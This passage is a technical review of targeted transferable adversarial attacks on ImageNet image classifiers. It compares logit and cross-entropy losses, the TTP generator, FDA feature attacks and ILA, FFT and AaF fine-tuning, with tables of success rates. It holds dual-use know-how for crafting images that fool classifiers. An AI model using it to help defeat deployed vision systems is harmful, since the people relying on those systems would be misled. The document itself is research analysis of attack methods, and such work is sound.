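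Shrinkage matters a great deal if the attack adds the gradients without rescaling them. Suppose ten early CE gradients have a factor near 1 and the next hundred have a factor of 0.01, with the gradients otherwise equal in size and no decay in the total. The hundred later gradients together contribute at most a tenth as much as the first ten could, so the early steps largely determine the sign of the total. Logit gradients have no such factor, so later steps can still change the sign.

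Li and colleagues' algorithm adds raw gradients, although their background section gives the standard formula. If their baselines kept the standard rule, their comparison changed the momentum as well as the loss. Zhao, Liu and Larson also print the standard formula, but their results depend on their released code. Shrinking gradients may account for part of the logit attack's lead if that code adds raw gradients, but cannot explain it if the code normalizes each gradient first. The published formula and success rates don't show which rule the code follows.

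The evidence that the gradient's direction matters is clearer. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss that subtracts the average CE over all classes from the CE for the target. The logarithms cancel, leaving −zₜ plus the average of all the scores. They found that an ImageNet classifier's scores almost always sum to roughly zero, so their loss is close to the logit loss. The gradient of their loss with respect to the scores keeps the same direction throughout the attack, and it lowers all rivals equally instead of concentrating on the strongest.

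They compared this loss with CE in the plain loop, without momentum, where gradient size cannot matter. With ResNet50 as the source model, the new loss raised success from 0.5% to 3.9% on DenseNet121 and from 1.0% to 9.9% on ResNet152. The target class's average rank on DenseNet121 improved from 321st to 161st. These success rates are low, but the difference between the losses must come from the gradient's direction. With momentum, DI and TI added, again over 200 steps, success on DenseNet121 was 38.2% for CE, 55.3% for Po-Trip and 70.2% for the new loss, a pattern much like that in Zhao, Liu and Larson's results.

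The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, raises the target's score and lowers that of the strongest rival class. Without its optional cap, its gradient with respect to the scores doesn't shrink, so it should match the logit loss if a steady gradient were all that mattered. Zhao, Liu and Larson found it consistently worse, with or without the cap, and an earlier version of their paper reported an average deficit of 20% with ResNet50 as the surrogate. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's score. That fits an explanation based on the gradient's direction, since the victim's strongest rival classes may differ from the surrogate's.

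But the gradient's direction may not be the whole explanation. C&W did worse than CE early in the run, but Zhao, Liu and Larson's description implies that it later caught up. CE pushes down the logits of all the rival classes, while C&W pushes down only one, so direction alone doesn't obviously explain how C&W caught up. C&W's steadier gradient could have helped if the code adds raw gradients.

Their explanation for Po-Trip's poor ensemble results has a similar difficulty. They argue that its growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. But a signed step changes each pixel value by the same fixed amount, however large the gradient is, and larger steps slightly improved the attacks in their tests. Growing gradients could still give recent steps too much weight in an undivided momentum total, but that is a different problem from overshooting.

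When an attack adds two losses, gradient size matters even with signed steps, because the larger gradient has more influence on the combined direction. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that makes the features of the whole image and of a local part of it more alike. The term improved the logit attack less than expected, which the paper attributes to the logit loss being unbounded while the similarity term is bounded. More precisely, a CE gradient would fade and let the added term have more influence, but the logit gradient does not fade. An attacker who adds a term to the logit loss may therefore need to adjust their relative weights. *Logit Margin Matters* instead keeps CE and rescales the logits to delay saturation.

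### Surrogates and victims that remained difficult

Even with the longer run and the logit loss, the iterative attack had low success rates from poor surrogates. From VGG16, it reached 13.2% on DenseNet121 and 11.2% on ResNet50. From Inception-v3, it didn't exceed 5.3% on any victim. The repeat runs in *Logit Margin Matters* were similarly low, at no more than 13.9% from VGG16 and 3.0% from Inception-v3. TTP reached 45.77% from VGG19 to DenseNet121 in Naseer and colleagues' test, so generators may keep more of their advantage when the surrogate is poor, although the two protocols differ.

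Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that skip connections make ResNet50 and DenseNet121 better surrogates, since VGG16 and Inception-v3 lack them. They didn't test this by adding or removing connections.

Inception-v3 was also the hardest model to attack. The logit attack reached only 9.4% on it from ResNet50 and 7.6% from DenseNet121. Zhao, Liu and Larson tentatively attribute this to its unusual design, which combines filters of several sizes and has two auxiliary classifiers, but leave the question to future work. The logit attack did reach 85.5% on Inception-v3 after 100 steps in the easy ensemble test, with five surrogates, including two other Inception-type networks. Inception-v3's resistance seems to depend heavily on which surrogates the attacker has.

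Optimising a single image can produce a pattern that works on many, although Naseer and colleagues explained the generators' lead by saying that it cannot. Zhao, Liu and Larson started the logit attack from a plain grey image, made one pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added each pattern to all 1,000 test photographs. The patterns made on ResNet50 produced the chosen label 22.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% for patterns made with CE, and those made on VGG16 did so 65.9% of the time. However, a pattern that works across photographs doesn't necessarily work across networks. VGG16's patterns worked on far more photographs than those from the other three networks, yet VGG16 was one of the two poorest surrogates.

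## The logit attack against TTP at two perturbation budgets

Zhao, Liu and Larson also compared the logit attack, run for 300 steps, with TTP on the 1,000 competition images and the ten target classes of the 10-Targets protocol. Both attacks had access to the same networks, either ResNet50 alone or an ensemble of four ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The victim models were DenseNet121 and a VGG16 with batch normalisation. The table gives targeted success rates (%) and the logit attack's lead in percentage points.

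| Budget | Surrogate | Victim | TTP | Logit | Logit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 79.6 | 75.9 | −3.7 |
| ε = 16 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | 78.6 | 72.5 | −6.1 |
| ε = 16 | Four ResNets | DenseNet121 | 92.9 | 99.4 | +6.5 |
| ε = 16 | Four ResNets | VGG16 | 89.6 | 97.7 | +8.1 |
| ε = 8 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 37.5 | 44.5 | +7.0 |
| ε = 8 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | 46.7 | 46.8 | +0.1 |
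| ε = 8 | Four ResNets | DenseNet121 | 63.2 | 92.6 | +29.4 |
| ε = 8 | Four ResNets | VGG16 | 66.2 | 87.0 | +20.8 |

TTP's scores at ε = 16 look like a fair reproduction. In a test about fifty times as large, Naseer and colleagues got rates on DenseNet121 within about 2 points of those above, both for ResNet50 and for the same four ResNets. Their tables have no results at ε = 8, so TTP's lower scores there can't be checked in the same way.

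### How far the results support the abstract

With one surrogate and ε = 16, the conditions of the original claim, TTP still beats the logit attack, but by only 3.7 points on DenseNet121. In Naseer and colleagues' table, TTP led the best iterative attack by 62 points for the same pair of models. The two comparisons used different images, but a change that large must come mostly from the iterative attack's loss, settings and number of steps.

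Zhao, Liu and Larson strengthened their claim about the logit attack as the paper developed. In their May 2021 draft, they reported results only at ε = 16 and called the attack competitive with the state of the art. The logit attack averaged 86.4% to TTP's 85.2%, and its lead came entirely from the ensemble tests. In the final version, they added results at ε = 8 and claimed in the abstract "even better results than the resource-intensive state of the art". Zhao's slides for a talk in February 2022 use a "greater than" sign to rank iterative attacks above generative ones, reversing the earlier view that iterative attacks transfer far worse.

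The abstract's claim holds for the ensemble at both budgets, and for ResNet50 to DenseNet121 at ε = 8. From ResNet50 to VGG16 at ε = 8, the two attacks are effectively tied, as they differ by only 0.1 points, or about ten attempts in 10,000. TTP does better in both single-surrogate tests at ε = 16. The body of the paper describes the results at ε = 16 as comparable, which is a more cautious claim than the abstract's.

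All the surrogates were ResNets, which suits the logit attack because it transfers much less well from VGG16 or Inception-v3. Generators can also score higher than TTP did. *Logit Margin Matters* later replaced TTP's loss with a rescaled cross-entropy and reported an average of 91.98%.

### Four surrogates instead of one

Replacing ResNet50 with the ensemble of four ResNets helped the logit attack about twice as much as it helped TTP. At ε = 16, the logit attack gained 23.5 points on DenseNet121 and 25.2 on VGG16, while TTP gained 13.3 and 11.0. At ε = 8, the logit attack gained 48.1 and 40.2 points, and TTP gained 25.7 and 19.5.

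Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP has less to gain from extra surrogates because it already learns good features of the target class from a single discriminator, by matching its outputs to a large set of real images. An iterative attack uses only one photograph, so it depends more on the surrogates for information about the target class. This explanation fits the results at ε = 16 better than those at ε = 8. At ε = 8, adding three more ResNets raised TTP's success on DenseNet121 from 37.5% to 63.2%, so the generator had not learned nearly everything it needed from ResNet50 alone.

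The generator may also be limited by having to produce a suitable perturbation for any photograph in a single pass, whereas the logit attack runs for 300 steps on each one. Naseer and colleagues' ensemble-trained generators reached 96.67% on ResNet50 and 95.48% on ResNet152, even though both networks had served as discriminators. The logit attack reached 99.4% on DenseNet121, which was not among its surrogates. A generator that fails on 3 to 5% of images even against its own discriminators is unlikely to do much better against a victim model, however many discriminators it has.

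TTP's gain from the ensemble also depended heavily on the target class. In Naseer and colleagues' test on an ordinary VGG16, the ensemble raised the success rate for "great grey owl" from 56.7% to 85.1% but left "French bulldog" at about 63%.

### The effect of halving the budget

When the perturbation budget was halved, TTP lost more percentage points than the logit attack in all four pairings. With ResNet50 alone, TTP lost 42.1 points on DenseNet121 and 31.9 on VGG16, while the logit attack lost 31.4 and 25.7. With the ensemble, TTP lost 29.7 and 23.4 points, while the logit attack lost 6.8 and 10.7.

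The ensemble results are hard to interpret because the logit attack's success rate was already close to 100% at ε = 16. At that budget it failed on 0.6% of attempts against DenseNet121, compared with 7.1% for TTP, so TTP failed about twelve times as often. At ε = 8 the failure rates were 7.4% and 36.8%, so TTP failed five times as often. The gap grew from 6.5 to 29.4 percentage points, which makes these results look like the strongest evidence that TTP performs poorly with a small budget, but the ratio of failure rates fell by more than half. The ratio also fell on VGG16, from 4.5 to 2.6. The logit attack may therefore have had a large advantage at both budgets, which success rates near 100% largely concealed at ε = 16.

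The single-surrogate results don't have this problem. On DenseNet121, TTP led by 3.7 points at the larger budget and trailed by 7.0 at the smaller one. Measuring success on a different scale could change the size of these gaps, but not which attack did better. On VGG16, TTP's 6.1-point lead at the larger budget disappeared at the smaller one. These changes are smaller than those in the ensemble tests, but they are better evidence that the smaller budget hurts TTP in particular.

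### The explanation from visible patterns

Zhao, Liu and Larson expected this result. They argued that TTP relies heavily on recognisable patterns of the target class, and that a smaller perturbation budget would degrade those patterns. As evidence, they compared images of perturbations with no size limit, in which TTP's showed the target class more clearly than the logit attack's. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) makes a similar observation about images altered at ε = 16 with "hippopotamus" as the target. TTP's changes look more suspicious to a human viewer, while those of the iterative attacks resemble noise. Both observations rest on a few example images rather than a measurement of how recognisable the patterns are.

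Zhao, Liu and Larson found signs of the target class in the logit attack's unlimited perturbations too, and concluded that targeted transfer in general depends on features that people and different networks share. If so, a smaller budget should hurt the logit attack for the same reason, and the difference between the attacks must arise because TTP depends on these features more or needs them to be stronger.

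In Naseer and colleagues' subset-source test from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, doubling the budget from 16 to 32 raised TTP only from 84.4% to 87.0%, while the iterative attack DIM rose from 16.2% to 26.0%. TTP therefore seems to gain little from budgets above ε = 16, at least against undefended networks. This is compatible with a sharp loss below 16.

Several experiments could test the explanation more directly:

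- An experimenter could take the logit attack's finished images at ε = 16 and clip them to ε = 8. If they lost as much as TTP's images, the cause would be clipping a finished perturbation, not the kind of pattern in it.
- Running the older generators GAP and CDA alongside TTP at both budgets would show whether generators in general lose ground or only the one trained to match the target class's distribution.
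- People could rate how recognisable TTP's pattern is for each target class. On Zhao, Liu and Larson's account, the classes with the most recognisable patterns should lose the most when the budget shrinks.

Later studies repeated the comparison at ε = 8 with stronger iterative attacks, but a stronger opponent doesn't reveal why TTP loses ground.

### Retrained or clipped generators

Zhao, Liu and Larson don't say whether they trained new generators for ε = 8 or clipped the output of existing ones more tightly. This matters because a TTP generator's raw output may lie far outside the budget, so the final clip can change it a lot.

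Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 120, and the smoothed generator output is 200 for one and 130 for the other. At ε = 16, clipping gives 136 and 130, so some of the contrast remains. At ε = 8, both become 128 and the contrast is lost. Where the output lies beyond the limit at both budgets, the smaller budget halves the change.

A generator trained at ε = 8 would compute its loss on images clipped to that tighter budget, so it could learn which increases and decreases in pixel values still work at half strength. The logit attack adjusts automatically because it clips at every step, which optimises each image for the budget being used.

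Circumstantial evidence suggests that the ε = 8 results came from clipping rather than retraining. Naseer and colleagues released trained generators for all ten classes, with both ResNet50 and the same four-ResNet ensemble as surrogates. Their evaluation command takes ε as an option, so anyone can run a released generator at ε = 8 without retraining it. Training new generators for the smaller budget would have taken twenty runs, one for each combination of class and surrogate. The close match with Naseer and colleagues' rates at ε = 16 is also consistent with using the released generators, although careful retraining would produce a similar match.

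The budget used in the original training is not entirely certain either. The released file names give the discriminator, source images, number of epochs and target class, but not ε.

If Zhao, Liu and Larson only clipped the output, TTP's scores at ε = 8 show what an attacker gets from ready-made generators. Generators trained for that budget would probably do better. An improvement of 7 points would erase the logit attack's lead from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, but erasing the ensemble lead on the same victim would take 29 points. If they retrained the generators, both attacks could adapt to the smaller budget, and the explanation from visible patterns becomes more plausible.

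### Sampling error and the choice of ten classes

Each score comes from about 10,000 attempts, ten for each photograph. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a success rate p would be √( p(1 − p) / 10,000 ), or about 0.4 points at 75.9% and 0.5 points at 44.5%. They aren't fully independent, because some photographs are easier to alter than others whatever the target. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts on a photograph succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 1,000 observations, and the standard error is about 1.5 points. Even then, TTP's 3.7-point lead on DenseNet121 would be about twice the standard error of the difference.

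Using only ten target classes is a larger source of uncertainty for anyone who wants to generalise beyond them. Naseer and colleagues' per-class results for transfer from ResNet50 to an ordinary VGG16 have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the ten classes were a random sample of ImageNet's 1,000, the standard error of their average would be 12/√10, or about 4 points.

Both attacks were tested on the same classes, so classes that are easy or hard for both have little effect on the gap. The uncertainty in the average gap depends on how much the gap varies from class to class, and Zhao, Liu and Larson don't report per-class rates. If the gap varied as much as TTP's rates do, its average would also have a standard error of about 4 points. The ensemble leads at ε = 8 would still be far too large to attribute to the choice of classes, but the leads of 3.7 to 8.1 points elsewhere in the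 table would be much less certain.

Results with more classes suggest that the ten target classes are easier than average for both attacks. When Naseer and colleagues went from 10 to 100 target classes, with ResNet50 as the discriminator, TTP's success rate fell by 4.2 points on DenseNet121 and 8.6 on VGG19. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests, the logit attack scored 3.4 points lower on DenseNet121 and 9.8 lower on VGG16 with the competition's own, much more varied targets than with the ten classes. The drops are similar, although the images and the VGG networks differ. TTP's small lead with one surrogate at ε = 16 is therefore probably not due to the choice of those ten classes. Neither paper reports a comparable test with more classes at ε = 8.

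## Feature-level attacks against the same iterative baselines

Feature-level attacks differ widely in how much training they require. FDA needs trained classifiers before the attacker can alter any image, while fine-tuning methods need no training and adjust an image produced by an iterative attack for a few more steps.

### How FDA models a target class

The simplest targeted feature attack imitates one image of the target class, so its results depend on which image is used. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduced FDA, which replaces that image with small classifiers that model the whole class. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and each classifier g takes the surrogate's features at one layer l and returns the probability that they come from an image of the target class t.

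To attack an image x, the attacker picks one layer and searches for the perturbation δ that maximises

g( fₗ(x + δ) ) + η · ‖fₗ(x + δ) − fₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₂

where fₗ gives the features at layer l. The g term makes the features resemble the target class, and the η term, which has a very small weight, rewards moving them away from their original values. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with random targets from all 1,000 classes, using 10 steps at ε = 16. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the g term alone succeeded on 12.6% of images and the full objective on 24.3%, compared with 2.9% for cross-entropy (CE) with momentum.

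Success depends heavily on the choice of layer. In both ResNet50 and DenseNet121, it peaked late in the third of the four groups of layers, and each surrogate's best layer was the same for every victim. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent the concept of a fire truck, while later ones encode it in a way specific to the network. VGG19 was a poor surrogate even at its best layer, with an average success rate of 2.3%. They found that its features separate the classes less clearly.

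An image attacked at one middle layer can look like a fire truck there and still not get that label at the output, even from the surrogate. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, therefore attacked N layers at once and added the ordinary CE loss H at the output. This version, FDA(N)+xent, maximises

Σₗ λₗ [ gₗ( fₗ(x + δ) ) + η · ‖fₗ(x + δ) − fₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₂ ] − γ · H( f(x + δ), t )

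with equal weights λₗ that sum to one. Both additions helped. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, again with 10 steps at ε = 16, one layer gave 19.4%, five layers 38.6%, one layer with CE 40.3%, and five layers with CE 57.9%. Momentum CE reached 3.0%.

That baseline is among the weakest iterative attacks, since it stops after 10 steps and uses neither diverse input (DI) nor translation invariance (TI). But FDA also stopped after 10 steps, so 57.9% may be well below what it can achieve. The DenseNet121 figure is also biased upward, because Inkawhich and colleagues chose ResNet50's layers one at a time, keeping whichever gave the most success on DenseNet121 for 200 held-out images. The search therefore used the victim network itself, though an attacker could run the same search with two networks of their own. The VGG16 result, 43.5%, doesn't have this bias.

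FDA may also suffer from the saturation that affects CE. The first FDA paper trains the perturbation with the loss −log g. The gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's raw score is −(1 − g), which fades as g approaches one. Inkawhich and colleagues observed middle layers that assigned the target class a probability of nearly 100%. This might explain how a CE term weighted at only γ = 0.0001 could add 20 points, because even a tiny term can steer the remaining steps once the classifiers' gradients have faded. The closest counterpart to the logit attack would maximise each classifier's raw score instead, but neither FDA paper tests that.

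### The contest without a budget

Zhao, Liu and Larson couldn't run FDA(N)+xent because its code wasn't public, so they used a test from the second FDA paper. In this test, the attacker starts from random noise instead of a photograph, sets no limit on the perturbation, and optimises each image towards a random class. They generated 4,000 images per attack with the same number of steps as FDA, and left out momentum because Inkawhich and colleagues had found that it hurts performance in this setting. The surrogate was ResNet50. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

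| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA(4)+xent | 65.8 | 48.1 |
| CE | 69.3 | 54.1 |
| Po-Trip | 88.1 | 67.8 |
| Logit | 84.1 | 74.2 |

All three iterative attacks beat FDA on both victims. The smallest gap, 3.5 points between CE and FDA on DenseNet121, is about three times the standard error for samples of this size.

FDA's two scores are identical to those in Inkawhich and colleagues' paper, so Zhao, Liu and Larson apparently copied them. The original experiment ran for 200 steps, and its plain CE baseline reached 10.1% on DenseNet121 and 6.1% on VGG16. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's version, CE reached 69.3% and 54.1%.

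This jump probably occurred because Zhao, Liu and Larson's attacks used DI and TI, while Inkawhich and colleagues describe neither for FDA or its baseline. When no attack altered its input, FDA led CE by 56 points on DenseNet121. When only CE altered its input, FDA trailed slightly. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker can gain at least as much from DI and TI as from training classifiers on four layers, with far less computation. It doesn't show whether the classifiers would still help an attack that already uses DI and TI. Both would be easy to add to FDA, which runs on the same loop.

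Results without a perturbation limit also don't reliably predict results with one. On DenseNet121, Po-Trip beat the logit attack by 4 points without a limit but lost to it by almost 18 in the same researchers' 300-step test at ε = 16. If removing the limit can reverse the order of two attacks that differ only in their loss, it could also change FDA's ranking. Starting from noise removes another difficulty, because there is no original object whose features the attack has to overcome.

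### FDA within the usual budget

Naseer and colleagues tested FDA at ε = 16 on photographs from ten classes. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for FDA's multi-layer version, the older generator CDA, and TTP.

| Surrogate → victim | FDA | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 48.3 | 75.7 | 84.4 |
| ResNet50 → VGG19 | 32.1 | 68.6 | 79.0 |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 69.6 |
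| DenseNet121 → VGG19 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 61.8 |
| VGG19 → DenseNet121 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 48.3 |

FDA comes last for every pair, though it is close to CDA when DenseNet121 is the surrogate. It did much better than both Po-Trip in the same study and the older attack that imitates a single image, which reached only 2.0% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121.

These scores probably come from short runs too. Naseer and colleagues used default settings for their baselines, and FDA(N)+xent's published default is 10 steps of size 2, which can't move any pixel value by more than 20. When they raised the budget from 16 to 32, FDA's success on DenseNet121 rose only from 48.3% to 52.3%. If they kept the defaults, that small rise is weak evidence of how much FDA gains from a larger budget, since the attack could have used only 4 of the extra 16.

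None of these tests compares FDA with a converged logit attack on the same images at the same budget, and results from separate studies allow only a rough comparison. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, FDA reached 57.9% after 10 steps, while Zhao, Liu and Larson's logit attack reached 29.3% after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300. The studies used different images, and Inkawhich and colleagues used only photographs that both networks classify correctly. Even so, FDA seems to make much faster progress early on, and a long logit run appears to overtake FDA's early score. How well FDA would do after 300 steps with DI and TI is an open question.

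The evidence for FDA's advantage is stronger when the surrogate and the victim learned from different data. Inkawhich and colleagues built two 15-class datasets from ImageNet that shared ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "snake", but no images. They trained a ResNet50 on one and a DenseNet121 on the other. FDA with five layers and CE succeeded on 63.1% of images, compared with 11.7% for momentum CE. In another test, the surrogate had learned all 1,000 classes and the victim only 15. FDA reached 45.5% without the CE term and 36.3% with it, so the attack got worse when it used information from the surrogate's output layer, on which the logit attack depends entirely. The iterative baseline again ran for only 10 steps, though, so the size of FDA's lead is unreliable.

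### Fine-tuning a finished attack

Suppose an iterative attack has turned the photograph x into x′. The intermediate level attack (ILA) takes the change that x′ produced in the surrogate's features at a middle layer k and looks for a new image z that produces a larger change in the same direction. It does this by maximising

( fₖ(z) − fₖ(x) ) · ( fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x) )

The formula contains no class label. If x′ was a targeted attack, z inherits the target through the direction of the change.

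*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) introduced ILA and left targeted perturbations to future work. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) found that, between a VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, ILA transferred better when it started from a 10-step attack than from a 100-step one, although the 100-step attack transferred better on its own. This may not hold for targeted attacks, which take much longer to converge.

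Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), by Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), strengthens features that support the target class and weakens those that support the original one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, which shares all three authors, extends it to averaging along fine-tuning (AaF). AaF works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary iterative attack for 160 steps to get x′.
2. Make copies of x′ with random patches masked out. For each copy, compute the gradient of the target's raw score with respect to the features at layer k.
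3. Average these gradients and blur the result, which gives a map of how strongly each feature supports the target.
4. Make the same kind of map for the original photograph and its original label, and subtract 0.2 times this map from the target's map. Call the result w.
5. Starting from x′, alter the image to increase the sum of w · fₖ(z), while staying within ε of x.
6. After a five-step warm-up, average the images from successive fine-tuning steps.

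FFT masks single pixels instead of patches, doesn't blur the map, and keeps only the last image. In AaF, later images count for more in the average:

z̄ = Σᵢ γ^(N−1−i) zᵢ / Σᵢ γ^(N−1−i)

With γ = 0.8 and N = 10, the last image has a weight of about 22%. Every zᵢ lies within ε of the original photograph, so their average does too.

The idea of averaging comes from neural network training, where averaging a network's weights late in training often helps it generalise. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports, with plots of individual examples, that FFT's images tend to circle the edge of a region where the target's score is high, and that their average lies nearer the centre. For ResNet50 and DenseNet121, AaF fine-tunes at the end of the third block of layers, very close to where FDA's single-layer attack worked best.

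### Gains over a 200-step attack

On FFT's code page, *TA feature FT* (2024), Zeng, Chen and Peng warn against comparing FFT directly with the logit attack, because the result depends mainly on the attack FFT starts from. They recommend comparing each attack with and without fine-tuning. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* makes this comparison on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images at ε = 16. The plain attacks run for 200 steps, while the fine-tuned ones run for 160 steps followed by ten of fine-tuning, with an additional warm-up for AaF. The fine-tuned attacks take fewer steps in total, but FFT and AaF also need a gradient for each masked copy.

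The table gives targeted success rates (%) for the logit attack with each kind of fine-tuning, and for CE with and without AaF.

| Surrogate → victim | Logit | + ILA | + FFT | + AaF | CE | CE + AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 | 78.6 | 44.9 | 66.3 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
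| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 42.6 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 19.0 | 50.7 |
| VGG16 → DenseNet121 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| VGG16 → ResNet50 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet121 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet50 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

The full experiment covered five iterative attacks and twelve surrogate–victim pairs. AaF improved on the plain attack in all 60 combinations and was the best of the three fine-tuning methods in 55. The CE and CE + FFT figures for ResNet50 are identical to those on the FFT code page, so they come from one experiment reported twice.

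The logit attack is still improving slightly after 200 steps, so some of the smaller gains may come from stopping the plain run early. ILA is within about a point of Zhao, Liu and Larson's 300-step logit results from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, from ResNet50 to VGG16 and from VGG16 to DenseNet121, while AaF is 6.1, 6.6 and 2.3 points ahead. From DenseNet121 to ResNet50, even ILA is almost 10 points ahead of the 300-step run, so early stopping can't explain all the gains.

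Fine-tuning helps CE most, but the choice of loss still matters. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, CE with AaF falls short of the plain logit attack. Part of CE's gain may also come from a change of loss, because FFT and AaF build their map from the target's raw score, which the logit attack maximises. ILA is a partial check because it uses no class score after the first attack. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, it raised CE from 44.9% to 61.9%, slightly more than FFT's 60.4%, so a large gain doesn't require a change of loss. From DenseNet121 to VGG16, however, the change of loss may matter, since ILA raised CE from 11.3% to only 27.6%, while FFT reached 34.8% and AaF 50.3%.

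It is harder to say how much of AaF's lead over FFT comes from averaging, because AaF also changes the masks, blurs the map and adds a warm-up. Another useful control would average the last few images of an ordinary logit attack, with no feature-space step.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* concludes that fine-tuning helps more in harder cases. This is true of relative gains, with AaF more than tripling the logit attack's success rate from Inception-v3 to DenseNet121. In percentage points, however, the table's largest gain for the logit attack is 17.5, from DenseNet121 to ResNet50, and the smallest is 3.9, from VGG16 to DenseNet121. Using intermediate features doesn't make up for a poor surrogate. With VGG networks, AaF stays below 20% and FDA reached 6%, whereas TTP scored 48.3% from VGG19 in Naseer and colleagues' test. The protocols differ, but a gap this wide suggests that TTP's advantage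 with such surrogates comes from something other than access to their middle layers.

More recent feature-level attacks change the features during the main attack. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, clean feature mixup mixes in features from other images in the same batch, so the perturbation has to compete with them. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) combines these clean features with perturbations that the attack learns as it runs.

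## Changing only the loss used to train the generator

TTP differs from the older generators in its loss, its distorted training copies and its smoothing, so its lead over them could come from any of the three. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng et al.) kept TTP's generator and training set-up but replaced the loss. With plain cross-entropy (CE), the generator came within 4 points of TTP on average across the victims. With the surrogate's scores divided by five before computing CE, it beat TTP on every victim and needed no images of the target class.

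### The margin and its saturation

The logit margin m is the target class's raw score minus the highest raw score among the non-target classes. Weng's team tracked this margin for 50 images during attacks on ResNet50, averaging it over the twenty highest-scoring non-target classes. With CE, the margin rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, after which the target and non-target scores fell together. With Po-Trip, it levelled off slightly later. The logit attack kept widening the margin throughout the run, although it raised the non-target scores too. The team argues that a wide margin on the surrogate helps an image cross the class boundaries of other networks.

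With only two classes, the target's probability depends on the margin alone:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

At a margin of 10, the target's probability p is 0.99995 and the CE loss is about 0.00005, so widening the margin further barely reduces the loss. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 5, the same margin is scaled down to 2, so p drops to about 0.88 and the loss rises to 0.13. The margin would have to reach 50 for p to return to 0.99995.

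Temperature also changes which rivals the attack suppresses. CE pushes down each rival in proportion to its probability. If one rival's score is 5 higher than another's, CE pushes it down 148 times as hard at T = 1 (plain CE) but only 2.7 times as hard at T = 5. At very large T, CE pushes all rivals down nearly equally, as the loss proposed by Zhang and colleagues does. *Logit Margin Matters* shows that the gradient's direction then also approaches that of the logit loss, because an ImageNet classifier's weights for all classes sum to nearly zero.

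The team also tried two corrections that need no fixed temperature:

- Margin calibration divides the scores by the current gap between the two highest. Once the target ranks first, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The divisor has to count as a constant when the attacker computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the loss would be the same at every margin and give the attack no direction.
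- Angle calibration drops CE and maximises the cosine of the angle between the image's final features and the classifier's weights for the target class. It ignores the length of both vectors, so the attack can't improve its score just by making the features larger.

### The generator experiment

Weng's team trained generators against ResNet50 with 50,000 ImageNet source images, as in TTP, and tested them at ε = 16 under the all-source 10-Targets protocol. The table gives targeted success rates (%) and includes Naseer and colleagues' results for GAP, the older CE-trained generator. The last column gives the average across the four victim models.

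| Generator | ResNet50 (surrogate) | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | WRN-50-2 | Victim average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 96.81 | 58.47 | 71.72 | 64.89 | 61.82 | 64.2 |
| CE in TTP's set-up | 97.15 | 70.44 | 78.96 | 76.22 | 78.24 | 76.0 |
| TTP | 97.02 | 78.15 | 81.64 | 80.56 | 78.25 | 79.7 |
| CE, T = 5 | 99.18 | 86.65 | 90.55 | 90.30 | 93.22 | 90.2 |
| Margin | 98.85 | 80.76 | 87.32 | 86.79 | 89.86 | 86.2 |
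| Angle | 99.17 | 93.09 | 93.62 | 93.19 | 94.37 | 93.6 |

The published averages are 80.20% for CE, 83.12% for TTP and 91.98% for CE at T = 5, which are higher because they include the surrogate. The journal version added generators trained with margin and angle calibration, and angle calibration did best at 94.69%.

Replacing the ImageNet source pool with 50,000 paintings barely changed the ranking. With the paintings, CE at T = 5 averaged 87.4% on the four victims, compared with 77.5% for TTP.

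### How much of TTP's lead needs distribution matching

The new CE generator uses the same basic loss as GAP but scored about 12 points higher on the victim models. TTP led GAP by about 15 points, so roughly three-quarters of that lead remains when CE replaces TTP's loss. On WRN-50-2 all of it remains, since CE and TTP differ by 0.01 points. Distribution matching matters more on VGG19, where it leads CE by almost 8 points.

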